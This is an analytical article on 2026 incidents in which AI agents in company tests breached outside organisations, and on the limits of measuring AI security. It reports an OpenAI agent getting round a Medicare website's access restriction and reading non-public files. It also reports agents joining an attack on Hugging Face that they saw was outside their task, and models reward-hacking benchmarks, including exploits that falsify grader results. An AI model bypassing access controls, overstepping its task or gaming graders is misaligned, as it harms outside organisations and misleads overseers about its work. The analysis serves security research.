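Another OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website before the attack on Hugging Face. The government learned of this nearly two months after Hugging Face learned who had attacked it. The website is run by an agency called Services Australia and has statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The agent was looking up public spending on medicines in an internal OpenAI test. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), the website denied it some of the information. On 18 June the agent got round the restriction, opened files that weren't public and wrote files to an internal server. The government has found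 no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that it viewed unpublished aggregate statistics and the names of internal files.

This agent needed the internet for its task, so OpenAI couldn't rely on isolation. The test seems to have depended on the agent giving up when a website refused a request, or on the website being able to enforce the refusal if the agent persisted. It isn't clear which of OpenAI's usual safeguards were running.

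Services Australia didn't notice the intrusion. OpenAI found it on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' past behaviour. OpenAI notified the agency 30 days later, on 10 September, and told reporters that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". It e-mailed the notice to a public mailbox that normally receives reports of software flaws. Services Australia informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for national cyber security, on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard the following weekend, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* describes. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that government e-mails and texts show delays within the government too.

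The 84 days from access to notification therefore divide into two periods with different causes. Neither organisation detected the access for the first 54 days, and better monitoring at either one could have shortened that period. OpenAI then knew about the access for 30 days before telling Services Australia, and better monitoring wouldn't have changed that delay. Faster notification probably wouldn't have stopped the agent, which may have finished within minutes. But Services Australia didn't know until September that its website had a weakness that somebody else might use.

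OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the same day that it made the connection. Hugging Face was already investigating and had published its disclosure, whereas nobody in Australia was asking questions. In a report published on 26 August, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who decides to notify affected organisations. By then it had known about the Medicare access for 15 days, and it did not tell Services Australia for another 15.

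The Australian government has set up a taskforce to review the incident and consider whether anyone broke the law. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation will also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach. That is the right question for measuring the website's security, because the government's own monitoring should have detected the breach first. OpenAI's delay explains only why the government heard about it late.

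### Tests that reached real organisations

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that one model produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

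People who run a hacking test assume that everything the agent can reach belongs to the test. If a setting is wrong, the agent may attack an outsider's system while following its instructions. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Better training might have helped there, but someone has to check the settings to catch a misconfigured test.

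Meta and Google have also disclosed misconfigured tests, and the testing contractor Irregular was involved in this group of incidents. When an AI company uses a contractor, both organisations' settings have to be right. If each assumes the other has disconnected the test from the internet, both may follow their own procedures correctly and still run a connected test. Either could check the connection by trying to reach a harmless outside address from inside the test before the agents start.

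In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These measures prevent a repeat while they last, but the company also learns less about what its models can do.

### How long did people take?

| Incident | First access | Victim noticed | AI company found out | AI company told the victim | Access to notification |
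|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Did not notice | 11 August | 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (public disclosure 30 July) | Unknown |
| Meta's and Google's tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Even the nine-day lag for Hugging Face depends on which event counts as the first access. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated run created a project on Hugging Face's platform without permission. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack, but counting from that date would make the lag 55 days.

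Averaging the lags would also mislead, because the table can include only incidents that somebody has already discovered. If an agent got into a system on 1 August and the victim heard about it 84 days later, on 24 October, the case would be missing from any list compiled in early October. Recent months will therefore look quieter than they were, and the known lags will tend to be shorter than the true ones.

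### Ten runs in 122

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines AI models, ran a test that, unlike the incidents, includes a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. With safeguards switched off, agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 15%). Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has said incidents involving the institute and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

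It would be wrong to conclude that one agent in 12 misbehaves in ordinary use. To get from the test to ordinary use, one would need to know at least how many of these actions the missing safeguards would have let through, and how often ordinary work gives an agent similar reasons and opportunities:

rate in use = rate in the test × safeguards' miss rate × how common such situations are, relative to the test

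If the safeguard missed 11% of dangerous commands, as Claude Code's classifier did in Anthropic's study, the 8.2% would fall to 0.9%. If the safeguard were a person who missed 86.4%, as the paid testers in that study did, it would fall only to 7.1%. If such situations were also 100 times rarer in ordinary work than in the test, the two results would be 0.009% and 0.07%. None of these is an estimate, because the miss rates come from other tests and the factor of 100 is invented. But assumptions that look reasonable can change the result by a factor of nearly 800, from 7.1% to 0.009%. Even a rate of 0.009% can matter, because a million runs would produce about 90 such actions.

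OpenAI's data show that a tester could raise the rate of misbehaviour just by adding impossible tasks or allowing more time. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had longer to work.

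The institute's figure is still useful for comparing models on the same tasks. Running the 122 again with the safeguards on would measure how much they help, at least in that setting.

### Why the incidents don't give a rate

The Hugging Face attack involved about 700 of the "tens of thousands" of agents OpenAI had launched. The share that attacked would be about 3.5% if there were 20,000 agents, or 0.8% if there were 90,000. Neither figure would predict what happens next time, because the agents weren't acting independently. They read one another's messages, handed out assignments, shared what they found and persuaded each other to attack, so their actions are closer to one event than to 700.

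Across companies, the number of known incidents depends on how well people look and how willing they are to tell:

known incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share disclosed

A company that has five incidents, notices four and discloses all four will look twice as dangerous as one that has 40, notices two and discloses both. An increase in disclosed incidents over time is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI found the Medicare access because it was searching its records for misbehaviour, and it had disclosed six other cases the week before that one became public, according to ITPro. More searching must account for some of the increase in 2026, but more capable agents are probably causing more incidents too.

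Most of these incidents also arose in testing or training, often with safeguards off, so they are poor evidence about what happens when a customer uses a coding agent with its normal protections. But a research environment is itself a deployed system, and OpenAI's was connected closely enough to the outside world for outsiders to be harmed. Agents attacked Hugging Face and Services Australia, which had no say in whether those agents were customer products. The incidents are therefore good evidence about the security of research environments.

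A single case can also disprove a claim. If a company says that agents in its sandbox can't reach the internet, one confirmed escape refutes that, even if nobody knows how many runs there were. The dates also prove that an alert can reach the right people and change nothing, though they can't show how often this happens.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. A log would be much more useful for measuring security if it also recorded the number of runs and alerts, and how often staff looked at an alert and decided to carry on. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could check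 those numbers.

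## Can security be measured at all?

Counting runs and alerts would give better estimates of failure rates, but some experts doubt that any such figure measures security. Gary McGraw, co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which studies AI security, thinks no benchmark can measure it. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research goes further, arguing that no observation can show that a system is secure.

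### A property of the whole system

The Berryville institute published its paper *No Security Meter for AI* in May 2026. In its announcement, the institute compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when specialists concentrated on one common programming error, the buffer overflow, and on hiring people to break into finished products, much as they now mostly discuss prompt injection and red teams. Software engineers later learned to inspect the code and the design as well, and then to compare companies' working practices, as BSIMM does. The institute expects AI security to develop in a similar way and recommends good assurance processes in the meantime, but it doesn't expect this to produce a security meter. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the paper a "good report" when he reprinted its summary in *On AI Security* (Schneier 2026).

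The main argument is that security is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to a combination of parts rather than to each part separately. In the *Epilogue* to his textbook, van Oorschot explains that two components that each have a security property may lose it when they are connected. For example, one agent might be able to read confidential files but not send anything, while another can send e-mail but has no access to secrets. Neither can leak a file alone, but if a company lets them exchange messages, a planted instruction may get the first to pass a file to the second. The opposite can also happen, as when a trained crew makes up for an unreliable autopilot. Van Oorschot thinks researchers know little about such properties in real systems.

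McGraw also objected in Fortune (2026) that many benchmarks tend to measure how well AI performs security tasks, not how secure the AI is. A model that is excellent at finding flaws in software may still follow an instruction hidden in a web page. Publishing a benchmark can also make it less useful, because later models may learn from its questions and answers.

These are good reasons not to treat a model's score as the security of the system around it, but they don't show that emergent properties can't be measured. Road safety depends on drivers, vehicles, road design and policing together, and a country can still measure it by counting deaths per billion kilometres. The researchers who listened to federal agents' radios measured a whole system in much the same way. McGraw's advice also depends on measurement, because a company needs evidence of outcomes to know which assurance processes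 are good.

He is right that there is no security meter, if a meter has to give one reading that suits every purpose. Yahoo! users' passwords gave about 9 bits of protection against one kind of attacker and about 20 against another, and the average of the two would not describe the protection against either.

### Claims that nothing can refute

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a break-in proves a system was insecure, but a year without one doesn't prove it is secure, because a break-in could still happen. He mentions that he had used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. No number of further years without incident would disprove the claim that somebody will eventually guess it.

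The asymmetry matters most for claims that a safeguard is necessary. To refute "every secure system has safeguard X", somebody would have to show that a system without X is secure, which no observation can establish. However, one successful attack on a system with X refutes the claim that X is *sufficient*.

Lists of required security measures tend to grow, because a new attack is a reason to add a safeguard but no evidence can show that an old one was unnecessary. Treating each rule as necessary leads to a requirement that nobody can meet. Herley's example is the advice to use a different strong password for every account. A person with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to remember 4,525 bits, 4,000 for the passwords and 525 for which password belongs to which account. That is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of π.

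Saying only that X "improves" security doesn't help much. If people with and without X have the same number of incidents, a defender of X has three replies. X may be a backup, like a lifeboat, which makes no difference until the ship sinks. Attackers may currently prefer an easier route. Or the attack may be too rare for the study to detect a difference. The last reply is often correct. If an attack hits one user in a million each year and a safeguard halves that rate, a study would need to follow about 47 million people in each of two groups for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

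Herley's solution is to say in advance when the safeguard should make a visible difference:

outcome with X, under stated conditions > outcome without X, under the same conditions

If the conditions hold and the outcomes are the same, the claim is false. The conditions have to be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because someone can always say the attacker in the study wasn't motivated enough. A claim that something bad will happen also needs a time limit.

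Approval prompts are a good example of the difference:

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| An agent without approval prompts is insecure | Nothing |
| This agent is secure | Strictly, one successful attack; in practice, the maker can say that it never promised to stop that one |
| People in a paid coding study will block at least half of the clearly dangerous commands shown to them | A catch rate well below 50%, such as the 13.6% in Anthropic's study |

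Planting the dangerous command in every session also solved the problem of rarity, because Anthropic didn't have to wait for an agent to do something terrible on its own. However, a planted test measures how often people catch such a command, but not how often one will appear.

Herley is a little too pessimistic about studies that find no difference. A large one can refute the claim that a safeguard helps a lot, even though it can't rule out a slight benefit. The phishing trial in San Diego found that training reduced clicks by about two percentage points. A supplier can still claim that its lessons improve security, but not that the same lessons would have halved clicks at that hospital.

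Some researchers would also question whether security has to meet this standard. Herley doesn't insist that unfalsifiable claims are unscientific, and *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, which he wrote with van Oorschot, found little clarity about what "scientific" means in their field. His practical objection, which doesn't depend on the definition, is that an organisation with a limited budget has to choose between safeguards and can't rank claims that fit every possible result.

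### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Even a well-specified claim is hard to test when failures are rare. If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

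If 100 independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is still about 3%. To claim with the same confidence that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes, and for one in a million, about three million.

Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Anthropic's models in auto mode, and no attack succeeded. If all 720 attempts on a model were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate would be about 3/720, or 0.4%. But an attack that fails once will probably fail again when repeated word for word. If the repetitions add no information, the sample is effectively 72 attempts, and the bound is about 3/72, or 4%.

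The truth is probably somewhere in between. Statisticians describe the similarity of repeated attempts by a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree:

effective number of attempts = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, the 720 attempts give as much information as about 131 independent ones, and the upper bound on the success rate is 2.3%. A test with no successes can't provide an estimate of ρ, because every result is the same. The choice of ρ matters to anyone whose agents read the open web. If 10,000 agents read a page with an attack like these, the bound allows up to about 40 successes with ρ at 0 and about 400 with ρ at 1.

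Finding zero successes with auto mode on is also weak evidence that auto mode helped. The 0.09% success rate with permission checks off is consistent with two successes in 2,160 attempts on the three Claude models. If auto mode had no effect and the attempts were independent, a second run would still have about a one in seven chance of producing no successes.

All these bounds apply to scenarios like the 72 in the test. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had hired, tuned the attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result shows how well attacks built for one model work on its successors. A criminal would be more likely to tune attacks on the current model.

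### Attackers who keep looking

The 3/n rule assumes that future attacks will be drawn from the same pool as the tested ones. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 attacks and only one works. A tester who draws at random will succeed 0.1% of the time on average, and has nearly an even chance of seeing no success in 720 draws. An adaptive attacker keeps searching until he finds the attack that works, then uses it every time, so his success rate against the same system is 100%.

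In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got success rates above 90% against most of them, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. A larger fixed test would only have narrowed the margin of error around the wrong answer.

Van Oorschot explains why passing a test cannot guarantee security. An ordinary software test checks whether a program meets its specification. A security test must also check the assumptions about what an attacker can do, and nobody has a reliable method for that. If the tester underestimates the attacker, the system may pass and still fail in use.

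The best reply is to state how hard the attackers tried. A report could give the number of attempts, the hours of skilled work, the computing budget, and whether the attackers could see the safeguards' code or only their responses. Password strength in bits is already a measure of this kind, because it represents the number of guesses an attacker would need. A company might claim that fewer than one skilled tester in 20 can make its agent leak a file within 40 hours. If 60 testers tried independently and all failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be 5%, which barely supports the claim. Several successes would be strong evidence against it.

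Whether a defence can withstand an attacker with unlimited resources is a separate question from how much effort it takes to break. Nasr and colleagues chose to give their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how difficult each defence was to break. A defence that takes a week of expert work to defeat may be adequate for a small shop's mailbox but useless for a bank. The effort required can fall quickly once somebody publishes a method or automates the work, so a claim about effort should include a date.

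### Comparing one safeguard with another

A buyer often needs to know only which of two safeguards is better, which is easier to establish than how often either fails in use. Running the same attacks against both ensures that neither looks worse because it faced harder attacks. In Trajectory Labs' test, the success rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correspond to 137 successes in 720 attempts with full access and 42 with the automatic reviewer. The reviewer cut successes by about 69%, so it was clearly worth having against these attacks, whatever share of real attacks would get through.

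Repetition also weakens comparisons. Each scenario ran only ten times, so the 42 successes must have come from at least five scenarios. If they came from exactly five, there were successes in five scenarios for GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewer and in none for a Claude model in auto mode. Two equally secure products would produce a result that lopsided about 6% of the time. The comparison without safeguards is much stronger, because its 137 successes must have come from at least 14 scenarios. The two companies' models also ran at different settings for how long they reason, "max" for OpenAI's and "high" for Anthropic's.

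An adaptive attacker can reverse the ranking of two safeguards, as happened with models in *AgentCanary*. The safeguard that does better against old attacks may have a flaw that nobody has looked for. A fair comparison therefore gives attackers the same time to adapt to each safeguard, rather than just replaying one set of attacks against both.

### Products that change during the test

Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that were publicly available on 17 July 2026. When Anthropic published the results on 7 August, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer the week before, which could change the results. The 5.83% success rate for Codex therefore came from a version that was already outdated when the results were published.

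People can also apply a measurement to products that nobody tested. In a later update, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, and warned that the published data covered only Claude Code. Even in the Claude Code test, Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, so the test left out any safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. Anthropic advises readers to treat the figures as a measurement of the underlying model, not of everything that might protect a customer.

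Rapid change makes rare failures even harder to measure. Showing that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds takes about 3,000 independent attempts, and the product may change before testers can write 3,000 distinct scenarios. Testers can pool attempts from several versions only if the changes between them don't affect the success rate, which is what they are trying to find out.

Companies can repeat a smaller test after every important change and record the exact version and settings each time. This can reveal that something has got worse, though it won't establish that the failure rate is very low. With about 250 dangerous commands per round, which a program can run overnight, a tester would have an 80% chance of noticing that a classifier's catch rate had dropped from 89% to 80%.

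### Scores that become targets

Once a score affects sales or promotions, people start working to improve the score. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable when it becomes a target. For example, a security manager whose bonus depends on a low click rate in phishing tests can earn it by choosing unconvincing e-mails, even while reporting the results accurately.

AI agents can exploit a score as well. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a program that grades the results, and *reward hacking* means getting a good grade without doing the task. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack at the University of California, Berkeley, to look for ways to do this in ten popular agent benchmarks. (The Berryville institute cites Berkeley research on eight.) BenchJack maps how a benchmark runs and grades an agent's work, searches for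 flaws, and then writes a program that tries to get the highest score without solving any tasks. The program must start the benchmark in the official way and can use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten benchmarks. It found a working exploit for each benchmark and got near-perfect scores on nine of them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, asks an agent to repair faults in real software, then runs tests to check the repair. The tests run in the same environment as the agent's submitted files, and nine lines of code in one of those files can change every reported result to a pass.

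Models have done similar things without BenchJack. The Berkeley group describes a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose makers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. For about a quarter of its correct answers, the model had looked up the real repair in the project's history. METR saw two models from 2025 cheat in more than 30% of its evaluation runs.

These benchmarks measure ability, not security, so the results don't prove that security benchmarks have the same flaws. But a security score may be even easier to raise without improving security. A developer can train a model to recognise a published set of attacks, or make it refuse so many requests that it does little harm but is also of little use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for a way to fool a scoring program, so a badly protected grader can also endanger outsiders.

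The usual remedy is to keep tests secret, as Apollo Research did with the attacks it kept from Anthropic. But a secret test becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody leaks a question. Suppose a company has 20 versions of an agent, 10% of attacks would succeed against each, and an outside laboratory scores them all on the same 72 secret scenarios. If the versions' results vary independently, the best one will typically score about 4% by luck. A company that releases that version and advertises the 4% misleads its customers, even though it reports the test result accurately. The laboratory can prevent this by retesting the chosen version on new scenarios.

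Better design helps too. Wang and colleagues at Berkeley had a coding agent repair each benchmark after BenchJack had beaten it. The original trick then almost always failed, so anyone who reran the old test would have thought the repairs had worked. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired benchmarks afresh, only four of the repairs had cut the share of tasks it could cheat on by more than half. SWE-bench Verified was still highly vulnerable. In the worst cases, the agent and the grader share an environment, and no small repair can separate them.

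Three rounds of attack and repair brought the four better-designed benchmarks below 10%, and two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, to zero. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends much the same procedure for security claims in general, which is to state a claim, look for counterexamples and revise it, as scientists and even mathematicians do. The two zeros support the claim that BenchJack found no way to cheat after three rounds. They don't prove that cheating is impossible, since BenchJack may have missed a way, and Claude Code did both the attacking and the repairing. Anyone with a better attack could refute that broader claim.
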